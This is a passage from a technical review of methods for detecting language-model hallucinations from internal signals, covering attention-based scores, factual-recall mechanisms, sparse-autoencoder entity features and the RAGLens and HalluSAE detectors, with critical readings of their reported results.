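where $H(A_t)$ is the entropy of the weights. With four positions and weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.45. It would be 0 if all four weights were 0.25, and 1.39 if one position received everything. The method averages this over the answer for each head and trains a logistic regression on the averages.

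For three models with three to seven billion parameters, AUROCs were about 0.84 on TriviaQA and between 0.78 and 0.80 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On GSM8K they ranged from 0.77 to 0.95. Because the formula contains $\log T$, text length could influence the score. Van Dijk tested prompt length, answer length, punctuation and the number of digits as detectors on TriviaQA, and all of them scored near chance, either just above or slightly below it.

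It is less clear what the score measures. The paper says that evenly spread attention may indicate missing knowledge, but also that hallucinations arise when attention concentrates on misleading tokens, so either pattern would fit its explanation. In the data, wrong answers more often had extremely high divergence at a few tokens, mostly names. Removing the 50 heads that mattered most to the classifier raised the AUROC from 0.858 to 0.872. This shows that the information is spread over many heads that largely duplicate one another, which also makes it risky to draw strong conclusions from the short list of inputs that SinkProbe kept.

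Another test used only the attention within the prompt, before the model had written anything, and still gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for the answer's tokens. Van Dijk concludes that some of the uncertainty comes from the prompt, for instance because it is ambiguous. But a classifier could get the same result by learning to recognise which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

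The scores for the other detectors come from other papers, so they are not directly comparable with those for attention divergence. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, attention divergence scored 0.78, topological divergence 0.71, EigenScore 0.68 and LLM-Check 0.48. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, attention divergence scored 0.835, about the same as Laplacian eigenvalues at 0.836, while a plain probe on hidden states scored 0.850. Attention divergence had its largest advantage over Laplacian eigenvalues on TruthfulQA, where it scored 0.906 against 0.829, but van Dijk had the models choose a letter from a list of options, while Binkowski and colleagues had them write an answer.

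### Outgoingness

Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, measure bottlenecks with Forman–Ricci curvature because, they argue, Laplacian eigenvalues also reflect many other properties of a network. The curvature is low for a link that carries much of the information between two parts of a network. In the last layer of all four models they tested, most heads had lower curvature for hallucinated answers.

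Full curvature takes too long to compute for long texts, so their detector uses a simplified version called outgoingness. For two linked tokens $u$ and $v$,

$$\text{outgoingness}(u,v) = d(u) + d(v)$$

where $d(u)$ is the total attention that token $u$ gives to other tokens. Since a token's weights sum to 1, $d(u)$ on this description is just 1 minus its self-attention. In the three-token map used earlier, $d$ is 0, 0.8 and 0.8, so the link between tokens 1 and 2 has an outgoingness of 1.6. The simplification drops the part of the curvature that takes alternative routes into account, which is the part that identifies bottlenecks. What remains is the diagonal of the attention map again. Consistent with this, adding self-attention as an extra input changed the AUROC by less than 0.015.

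The detector is a simple classifier trained on each head's attention entropy and three percentiles of its outgoingness. It beat both Laplacian eigenvalues and EigenScore in 13 of 16 comparisons, by about 0.03 on average. EigenScore, which needs no labelled examples, beat the trained Laplacian detector in 10 of the 16. The comparisons cover only TruthfulQA and Natural Questions, and TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, most of which were used for training.

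The most useful finding is that the direction of the effect varies by model. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, most heads had more self-attention in hallucinated answers than in correct ones, while in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B most had less, although the difference was less significant. A score such as LLM-Check's, which always treats low self-attention as a sign of hallucination, would therefore tend to rank some models' answers backwards. A classifier trained separately for each model avoids this problem by learning whatever pattern is present, but it does not assume a particular mechanism.

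Jalilifard and colleagues warn that their features cannot distinguish a failure to share context between tokens from a lack of knowledge or from normally functioning attention sinks, because all three distort attention in similar ways.

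## Factual errors as failures to recall an attribute of the subject

Research on factual recall offers a more specific hypothesis about closed-book errors than work on bottlenecks or attention sinks does. It describes the steps by which a model retrieves a fact. Retrieval could fail at any of these steps, and a detector could be applied at each one.

### Recalling a birthplace

Suppose a model has to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Researchers divide this query into a subject (Barack Obama) and a relation (born in the city of), and call the answer, Honolulu, an attribute of the subject. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, propose that recall takes three steps:

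1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add facts about Obama to the hidden state of "Obama", the subject's last token. This step is called enrichment.
2. Information about the relation moves to the final token, "of", where the model will predict the answer.
3. In later layers, attention heads at "of" attend to "Obama" and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

Their evidence comes from testing GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 queries that the model answered correctly. To find out when information moves, they used attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen tokens by setting the match between query and key vectors to minus infinity, so that the attention weight is zero. Information blocked in one layer could still pass in the next, so they blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the final token's attention to the subject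 in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the query lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the final token before information about the subject.

To study enrichment, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and took the 50 most likely words. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "throws". They then measured the share of the 50 words that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, while the average of the subject's starting vectors in GPT-2 gave 4%. Setting the output of ten early feed-forward blocks to zero reduced the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for the attention heads.

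To measure extraction, Geva and colleagues checked whether the word that a layer's attention heads promoted most strongly at the final token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, the two matched in at least one layer for 68% of queries, but for only 30% when the final token could not attend to the subject. The extracted word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the heads do more than pass on the most prominent word. In a patching experiment, giving the later heads an early-layer version of the subject's hidden states reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%, which suggests that extraction depends on enrichment.

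These interventions are good evidence for the three steps, though about a third of the answers showed no extraction by attention. The location of the steps may also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward blocks in GPT-based models but finds that Qwen-based models store factual associations more in attention.

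Geva and colleagues did not study wrong answers, so the idea that errors are failures of these steps needed separate tests. If errors do arise this way, a detector could look for a weakly enriched subject representation, low attention from the final token to the subject, or a final hidden state that contains no attribute of the subject. All three signals are available before the model generates its answer.

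### Attention to the constraints

In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) built a detector based on attention to the subject. They treat a question as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy. A question about the director of *Titanic* has one constraint, the film's title. A request for a book that Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two, the author and the period.

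For each head, the detector takes the largest attention weight that the final token $T$ of the prompt gives to any token $c$ of the constraint $C$. A logistic regression combines these weights across all layers $\ell$ and heads $h$, with $\sigma$ standing for the same logistic function as before:

$$P(\text{constraint satisfied}) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{\ell,h} w_{\ell,h}\,\max_{c \in C} A^{(\ell,h)}_{T,c} + b\Bigr)$$

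The maximum matters because the last token of a name isn't always the informative one. For the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., the model attends mostly to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr." If a question has two constraints, the detector multiplies their probabilities, so 0.9 for the author and 0.5 for the period give 0.45 for the whole answer.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the method, SAT Probe, on more than 40,000 prompts in ten datasets, using the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2. The table gives AUROCs for the 70B model. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer.

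| Question | Answered correctly | Attention | Confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 66% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 38% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 86% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 44% | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Person's mother tongue | 46% | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Person's citizenship | 69% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
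| Headquarters location | 66% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Book by author and period | 17% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Nobel winner by birth city | 21% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Word by first and last letter | 36% | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Across the three model sizes, attention beat confidence in 12 of 30 comparisons and tied in one. That is a respectable result for a detector that uses neither the answer nor its probability, but confidence requires no training or access to attention weights. Attention's lead is clearest on mother tongue and citizenship. The score of 0.98 comes from only 919 questions, and the classifier may have learned a shortcut, such as recognising names from one country whose language the model usually gets right.

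The subject's popularity is another possible explanation. Models answer more accurately about famous people, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict a player's popularity from the attention weights, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. They measured popularity by the number of links on the subject's Wikidata page. For the 70B model, this count alone scored 0.74 on basketball players, compared with 0.81 for attention, and 0.76 on football teams, compared with 0.77 for attention. Attention does better than popularity overall, but some of what it detects is whether the subject is well known.

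The experiments also bear on the objection that attention weight is not the same as information. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried using the length of the vector each head takes from the constraint, instead of the weight alone. On questions with one constraint, this never changed the AUROC by more than 0.05.

SAT Probe has two advantages over confidence. It can indicate which constraint the answer is likely to violate, while confidence gives one number for the whole answer. It can also predict errors before the model finishes its computation. For the two smaller models, attention weights from the first half of the layers predicted errors about as well as those from all layers on most datasets, so a system could stop early and save half the time on questions it would get wrong. However, someone first has to mark the constraints in the question. The researchers did this with templates, which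 is much easier than finding the constraints in an ordinary conversation.

### Failed enrichment and failed extraction

Low attention to a subject does not show whether the model lacks the fact or fails to extract it. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, tried to separate these cases. They applied the logit lens to the output of each feed-forward block at the subject's last token and recorded the best rank that the true answer reached in any layer. If the answer never entered the top 1% of the vocabulary (320 tokens for Llama-2), they classified the error as an enrichment failure. Otherwise they classified it as an extraction failure, because the answer was apparently available but the later attention heads did not select it.

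By this test, 78% of the errors of Llama-2-7B and 70% of those of Pythia-6.9B were extraction failures, compared with 33% for GPT-J. However, the threshold is easy to meet. If the true answer's rank were random and independent in each of Llama-2's 32 layers, it would enter the top 1% at least once in more than a quarter of cases. Real ranks are neither random nor independent, but some of the answers counted as available may have ranked highly by chance. An answer can also rank highly because of the subject's name alone, as "Italy" might for any subject with an Italian-sounding name.

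Yu and colleagues checked the division with a causal experiment. They measured how strongly the model preferred the wrong answer $o'$ to the true answer $o$:

$$y = \log\frac{p(o')}{p(o)}$$

They then added random noise to the subject's starting vectors, looking for noise that made the model prefer the true answer. Finally, they exchanged the output of one component at a time between the original and noisy runs and measured how $y$ changed. The largest effects came from lower-layer feed-forward blocks at the subject for enrichment failures, and from upper-layer attention just before the answer for extraction failures.

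This agreement with the rank test is good evidence that there are two kinds of failure. It is weaker evidence that the noise repaired recall, since noise can also help by obscuring a misleading subject. The paper also counts a noisy run as successful if $y < 1$, but the intended cut-off was presumably zero. With natural logarithms, a cut-off of 1 would count runs as successful even when the wrong answer was still up to 2.7 times as likely as the true one.

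The rank test needs the true answer, so it can only diagnose errors that are already known. Yu and colleagues therefore looked for outward signs of each failure. In extraction failures, the subject was more strongly associated with both the true and the wrong answer than in enrichment failures, and the association with the wrong answer was the stronger of the two. These errors were also more fragile, as 55% of the noise samples made the model switch to the true answer, compared with 14% for enrichment failures. Uncertainty is a less useful sign. The paper describes the model as less certain in enrichment failures, but the average entropies it reports are 4.54 for enrichment and 4.76 for extraction, which implies the opposite.

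### Errors that follow the normal path

Extraction failures pose a more basic problem for detectors based on recall, because they may involve the same steps as a correct answer. "Chicago" often appears near "Barack Obama" in training text, because Obama lived and worked there. A model that completes the birthplace query with "Chicago" may still have enriched the subject, attended to it and extracted an attribute.

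In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors miss such errors. They used 12,293 queries to ask Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people listed in Wikidata. For each answer, they blocked attention to the subject and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the model's prediction changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

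They then trained classifiers to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3-8B. The last three signals don't use the model's internals.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Final token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
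| Subject's popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every signal detects unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. Hidden states contain some information about associated errors, while answer probability and popularity contain almost none. Mistral-7B shows the same pattern, with the final token's hidden state scoring 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones.

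The labels partly determine the attention result. An error counts as associated only if the model depended on the subject more than it does for an average correct answer, so a detector that looks for neglect of the subject will have trouble finding these errors. The hidden-state results depend less on how the errors were labeled. In Llama-3-8B, the norm of the subject's hidden state was about the same for associated errors as for correct answers, but up to 5% smaller for unassociated errors. At layer 25, the final hidden states of unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while those of associated errors overlapped with those of correct answers.

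Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. An AUROC of 0.69 is still better than chance, so the evidence supports their conclusion but does not rule out a weaker signal of truth.

Associated errors make up a larger share of mistakes when the subject is popular. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama-3-8B's answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up nearly 30% of the mistakes about them. A detector based on recall can therefore catch many errors about obscure people, for whom the model has little to retrieve, but it is likely to miss a wrong birthplace for a famous person if the wrong city is strongly associated with that person. A benchmark full of obscure subjects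 will overstate how well such a detector works on questions about familiar ones.

The same limit affects attempts to teach a model when to refuse. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. With equivalent training on associated errors, it refused only 33%.

### Errors on facts the model knows

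A model can also answer a question correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, counted a fact as known if a model gave the right answer in all six attempts, and as unknown if it never did. They then asked the known questions again with altered prompts. When the prompt added only a request for factual and precise answers and one worked example, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Other prompts added a persona, a story about two students that contained spelling mistakes, or several wrong answers to earlier questions. Across three models and two datasets, 4% to 24% of answers to known questions became wrong.

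Simhi and colleagues divide errors by whether the model can give the right answer, whereas Cheang and colleagues' division into associated and unassociated errors depends on how much the wrong answer relied on the subject. Simhi and colleagues' division is useful in practice because its two kinds of error need different remedies. Adding an instruction to be factual corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and prompt, but at most 3.2% of those on unknown facts. Errors on unknown facts require an outside source or a refusal.

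A model's hidden states carry some information about whether it made an error despite knowing the fact, but not enough for a reliable detector. Simhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on hidden states to separate correct answers, errors on known facts and errors on unknown facts. Accuracy was 60% to 70% when the prompt contained earlier wrong answers and about 50% with the milder prompts, compared with 33% for guessing.

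Output confidence does not reliably identify errors on known facts either. In a follow-up, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured certainty by token probability, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors on known facts, but 10% to 40% of the errors were still classified as certain. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. About a fifth of these errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral-7B, and of at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. Gemma-2-27B's certainty in its errors was about the same as the 9B version's, or slightly higher.

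These confident errors don't seem to be random. When Llama-3.1-8B was tested on TriviaQA with two different prompts, 27% of the high-probability errors made under either prompt were made under both, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. *HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by both knowledge and certainty, since neither determines the other.

### Recall in reasoning models

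The models in these detection experiments answer directly, whereas many newer ones write out their reasoning first. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning helps with factual questions mainly by letting a model recall facts it has stored but cannot retrieve from the question alone. Asked about a band, the model might first write down details of the band's early years in Manchester, which then help it recall the answer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which recalling related facts accounted for most of the gain from reasoning. But the model can also hallucinate these related facts, which can lead to a wrong final answer.

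Reasoning probably changes what a recall-based detector should measure. By the time a reasoning model answers, it may take the attribute from facts it wrote earlier in its reasoning, so low attention to the subject in the question need not mean that recall has failed. Strong attention to those earlier facts doesn't show that the answer is correct either, because they may be false. A detector would have to check recall at each fact the model writes, and the subject of that fact may differ from the one in the question. *Thinking to Recall* offers some support for checking these intermediate facts. In a simulation, choosing reasoning that contained no hallucinated facts showed promise for making final answers more accurate.

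## Sparse-autoencoder features for known entities and unsupported claims

Recall-based detectors must infer from attention weights or whole hidden states whether a model recognises a subject. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could provide a more direct signal. If one of its features is active for names the model has learned little about and inactive for others, a detector can use that feature alone. The detector can also give a reason for its warning, such as "unfamiliar name" or "date missing from the document", which a plain probe cannot do.

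### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such features in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete statements about them, such as one naming a film's director. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

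They then recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each name. For a feature that might mark unknown entities, the separation score is

$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of those entities on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 80% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones scores 0.75. For features that might mark known entities, the subtraction runs the other way. To find features that work for any kind of entity, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score across the four types. A feature that scores 0.5 on every type therefore beats one that scores 0.9 on three types and 0.1 on songs. They also excluded features that are often active on random text.

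The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", while the top known-entity feature is active on the real names. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested both features on 800 entities not used in the search and found an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-entity feature and 0.745 for the unknown-entity feature. These are good results for single features, although discarding the borderline entities makes the task easier.

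In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a similar feature in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. It scored 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a plain probe. The confidence intervals overlap, so the probe may not be better, but the feature has no advantage in accuracy, and Vicentino says that it adds interpretability instead.

A model can recognise an entity and still answer incorrectly, for example by naming the wrong director of a film. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ran a separate search for features that differ between right and wrong answers, leaving out refusals and using the hidden state just before the answer begins. The best feature in Gemma 2B's chat version had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature is active on statements that something is unknown, such as that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

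### Steering refusals and inventions

To test whether the entity features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They added a multiple of a feature's direction $d$ to the hidden state $h$ at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha d$$

Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals, but the effect was weaker. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when steered with the known-entity direction. Altering the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction greatly reduced refusals.

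The autoencoder was trained on the base model, which has no chat training. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training taught the model to refuse by reusing an existing signal of unfamiliarity.

They also found a link to the recall account, in which later attention heads extract an attribute from the subject. Two such heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 18 and 20, attend more to known entities than to unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to the name, even when the entity was known, and steering with the known-entity direction increased it. The effect was subtler in the 9B model. Low attention to a subject, which SAT Probe uses as its signal, could therefore result partly from the model failing to recognise a name.

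### Refusal as the default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of how recognition might prevent a refusal. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to replace the model's feed-forward neurons with 30 million sparse features, and traced how these features influence one another on individual prompts.

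When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it has no record of such a person. The tracing suggests that a group of "can't answer" features produces this response. Features that are active in almost any chat activate this group, so declining to answer seems to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

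This account suggests how a hallucination could arise. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-entity features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised the name but could not recall a paper. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. When the model was asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, the same features stayed inactive and the model said it could not name a paper.

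A detector that uses these recognition features as a sign of reliability would have classified the false answer in the Karpathy example as reliable. This weakness is likely to be worst for familiar subjects, as with the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have explained only part of the mechanism. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity.

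### The features at normal strength

Che and Li examined the same problem in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, where the steering added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. They first confirmed the original effect. Gemma 2 2B declined to answer 33% of questions about unknown entities without steering and 79% when steered with the unknown-entity feature.

They then set the feature, at the name's last token only, to a value near the top of its range on ordinary prompts. The share rose by 1.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Setting the feature to the extreme value that steering produces raised the share by 12 points. Large changes along this direction evidently affect whether the model refuses, but the feature's ordinary variation seems to have little effect.

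Another test used entities with two names, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, or BFP4F. The model's accuracy was about 11 points higher when questions used the more common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name into the prompt with the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, while copying only the value of the known-entity feature recovered none. The hidden state therefore contains information that helps the model answer, but most of that information lies outside the feature.

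*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) also distinguishes detecting made-up entities from controlling how the model responds to them, in experiments on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Most of its experiments had only 20 to 55 questions per condition. The features may still be useful for detection, but these results weaken the argument that they should be reliable because they affect whether the model answers.

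### RAGLens step by step

The entity features apply mainly to closed-book questions. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, a method for detecting contextual hallucinations. It starts with every feature in one layer and selects those that best predict whether people labelled an answer as unsupported. For Llama-2-7B, it uses an existing autoencoder that splits the hidden state of a middle layer into 131,072 features.

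The labels apply to whole answers, but the features have a value at every token. RAGLens therefore keeps only each feature's highest value in the answer, a step called max pooling:

$$\bar z_k = \max_{t} z_{t,k}$$

If a feature reaches 8 at one invented date and is zero at the other 199 tokens, its maximum is 8 but its average is only 0.04. However, the maximum also tends to rise with answer length, because each feature has more chances to become active. A feature with a 0.1% chance of being active at any token will appear in about 10% of 100-token answers and 18% of 200-token answers. Xiong and colleagues prove that max pooling preserves useful information when features are rarely active, but the proof assumes that supported and unsupported answers are the same length. If hallucinated answers tend to be longer, the detector can also respond to length.

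The next step ranks the features by mutual information, the amount that knowing a feature's maximum reveals about the label. RAGLens sorts the values of each feature into up to 50 bins and computes

$$I = \sum_{b}\sum_{\ell} p(b,\ell)\,\log_2\frac{p(b,\ell)}{p(b)\,p(\ell)}$$

where $b$ is the bin and $\ell$ is the label. To take a simple case with two bins, suppose half of the answers are hallucinated and a feature is active in 80% of those but only 20% of the others. The mutual information is 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1. If the feature were active in half of each group, it would be zero. RAGLens keeps the 1,000 features with the highest scores.

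Finally, it trains a generalised additive model on these features. This resembles logistic regression, except that each feature has its own curve $f_j$ instead of a single weight:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{1000} f_j(\bar z_j)$$

A curve can, for example, let a feature affect the score only above a certain level. Because the contributions add up, they also show why a particular answer received its score, which is called a local explanation. If the constant is −1, a feature for unsupported dates adds 2, and a feature for well-supported words subtracts 0.5, then the total is 0.5 and the probability of hallucination is 0.62. The detector can then highlight the token where the date feature was highest.

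### How accurate RAGLens is

Xiong and colleagues compared RAGLens with 20 other detectors on RAGTruth and Dolly (AC), the datasets used to test ReDeEP. The table gives AUROCs. The hidden-state classifier is SAPLMA, an earlier method, and entropy measures output confidence.

| Dataset | Model | RAGLens | Best rival | Hidden-state classifier | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | 0.841 | 0.746 | 0.711 | 0.591 |
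| RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.850 | 0.803 | 0.591 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-2-7B | 0.876 | 0.795 | 0.650 | 0.607 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-2-13B | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.709 | 0.607 |

The best competing method is ReDeEP in every row except the second, where it is ITI, which trains linear probes on internal activations. RAGLens leads by a large margin with the 7B model and a smaller one with the 13B model. The entropy scores are probably too low, since they are identical for the two models, as are the doubtful scores in the ReDeEP paper.

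Much of the lead over the hidden-state classifier seems to come from how RAGLens processes its inputs. Xiong and colleagues replaced the SAE features with raw hidden states but kept the selection step and the additive model. Accuracy was about the same when the detector could use many inputs, which fits wider evidence that SAE features bring no consistent gain over plain probes on the same data. Hidden states did worse when the detector could use only a few inputs, especially on single-task datasets. The autoencoder therefore helps by concentrating the signal in fewer features, which matters if a person is going to read them.

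Max pooling and the additive model both help. The full method scored 0.819 on RAGTruth's summaries with Llama-2-7B. Using only the answer's last token instead of max pooling reduced this to 0.751, and replacing the additive model with logistic regression reduced it to 0.766.

The detector was more accurate with the values the encoder computes before it sets weak entries to zero than with the values after. On TofuEval, a set of meeting summaries, accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B was 69% with the earlier values and 56% with the later ones, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the useful information is apparently in weak activity that the autoencoder normally discards, so the detector may not rely only on clear, sparse concepts.

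Xiong and colleagues measured transfer by training the detector on one dataset and testing it on another. AggreFact contains news summaries by older models. The AUROCs below are for RAGLens with Llama-2-7B.

| Trained on | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| AggreFact | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| TofuEval | 0.775 | 0.616 | 0.785 |

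A detector trained on RAGTruth transfers well, scoring at most 0.03 lower than one trained on the target dataset. Xiong and colleagues credit RAGTruth's variety, since it covers three tasks and the other datasets cover only one each. Variety cannot be the whole explanation, because detectors trained on TofuEval also transfer well to RAGTruth, while those trained on AggreFact barely beat guessing there. RAGTruth and TofuEval both contain text written by large language models, so the detector may depend partly on what kind of model wrote the text.

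Within RAGTruth, a detector trained on summaries scored 0.825 on question answering but only 0.644 on text written from structured data. A detector trained on text written from structured data scored 0.539 on summaries.

The explanations may also help a model correct itself. Xiong and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B to revise 450 of its own answers, and human reviewers checked 45 of them. The reviewers found hallucinations in 71% of the original answers, 62% of those revised after a general warning, and 56% of those revised after a warning that listed the highlighted phrases. The difference between the two warnings is only three answers. Three AI judges rated all 450 and also found fewer hallucinations with the more specific warning, though the differences were smaller.

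### HalluSAE and Ghost Tracks

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to study hallucination in Gemma-2-9B's answers to closed-book questions. The method first chooses which layers to examine by measuring, in each layer, the squared distance between an answer's SAE features and the average for correct answers. The gap in this distance between hallucinated and correct answers grows sharply from layer 23 to layer 35, which the researchers compare to a phase transition in physics. The comparison may be too generous, because squared distances also grow if activations become larger in later layers.

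HalluSAE then looks for features that push the model towards a wrong answer. For feature $i$, with value $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, the score is

$$C_i = z_i\, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

where $u$ is the vector the model's final step uses to score a token. A high score means that the feature directly raises the wrong token relative to the correct one. The method averages the scores over the training examples, keeps the top 100 features and trains a logistic regression on them. It needs to know the correct answers during training but not afterwards.

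| Detector | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.929 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope (hidden states) | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| SAPLMA (hidden states) | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.628 | 0.719 |

The trained detectors learned only from HaluEval, so the TriviaQA column measures transfer. HalluSAE's AUROC there is just 0.015 above HaloScope's. This lead is hard to trust because the paper is inconsistent. Another passage gives HalluSAE's TriviaQA score as 0.840, randomly chosen features score 0.68 in one table and 0.62 in the appendix, and the share of HaluEval set aside for testing is 20% in one place and 15% in another.

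Chen and colleagues describe the selected features as causes of hallucination, but the score only traces a direct path to the output, and they did not test the claim by changing the features. For example, one feature that accompanies the wrong answer "1993" may simply promote that token, in which case it would presumably also be active when 1993 is correct.

*Ghost Tracks* offers a more general hypothesis. It follows features from layer to layer and reports that one feature tends to dominate when the output is factual, while several compete and none dominates when it is hallucinated. A detector based on this competition reached an AUROC of 0.903 on HaluEval with Phi-2, but only 0.722 with GPT-2 Medium and 0.650 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper calls its evidence preliminary and correlational. Because the results vary so much across three small models, it isn't yet clear that the pattern is general.

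### Labels written after selection

Autoencoders produce features without labels. For RAGLens, GPT-5 wrote the labels after seeing 24 examples of each selected feature, with instructions that described the feature as related to hallucination. That description could easily lead GPT-5 to label a feature for dates as "unsupported dates".

Xiong and colleagues tested one label, "unsupported numeric/time specifics", by having GPT-5 use it to predict how active the feature would be in 24 new examples. The predictions correlated with the real values at 0.67, accounting for about 45% of the variation. This is reasonable support for the label, but the test covered only one feature, and GPT-5 could see which three tokens had the highest activity in each example.

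Changing the source document is a better test of whether a feature responds to missing support. In one example, a news article reported that eligibility for a military medal had been renewed from January 1, without giving a year, and the summary added "2021". A feature labelled as detecting ungrounded numbers was highly active. It stayed active when the researchers added the year 2023 to the article, but its activity dropped when they used 2021 instead. Since the summary was the same each time, the feature must have responded to the relation between the two texts. Xiong and colleagues report similar results for one example each from two other tasks.

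Even an accurate label can mislead people about what a feature does. In an example where the source gave no age, Llama-3.1-8B wrote "at the age of 25" with the feature labeled "Unsupported numeric/time specifics" set to zero, and "at the age of an unspecified age" with it set to a high value. The label seems to describe a cause of invented numbers, which would mean that suppressing the feature reduces them. In this case, the feature acted more like a warning that usually doesn't change what the model writes.

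### False discoveries

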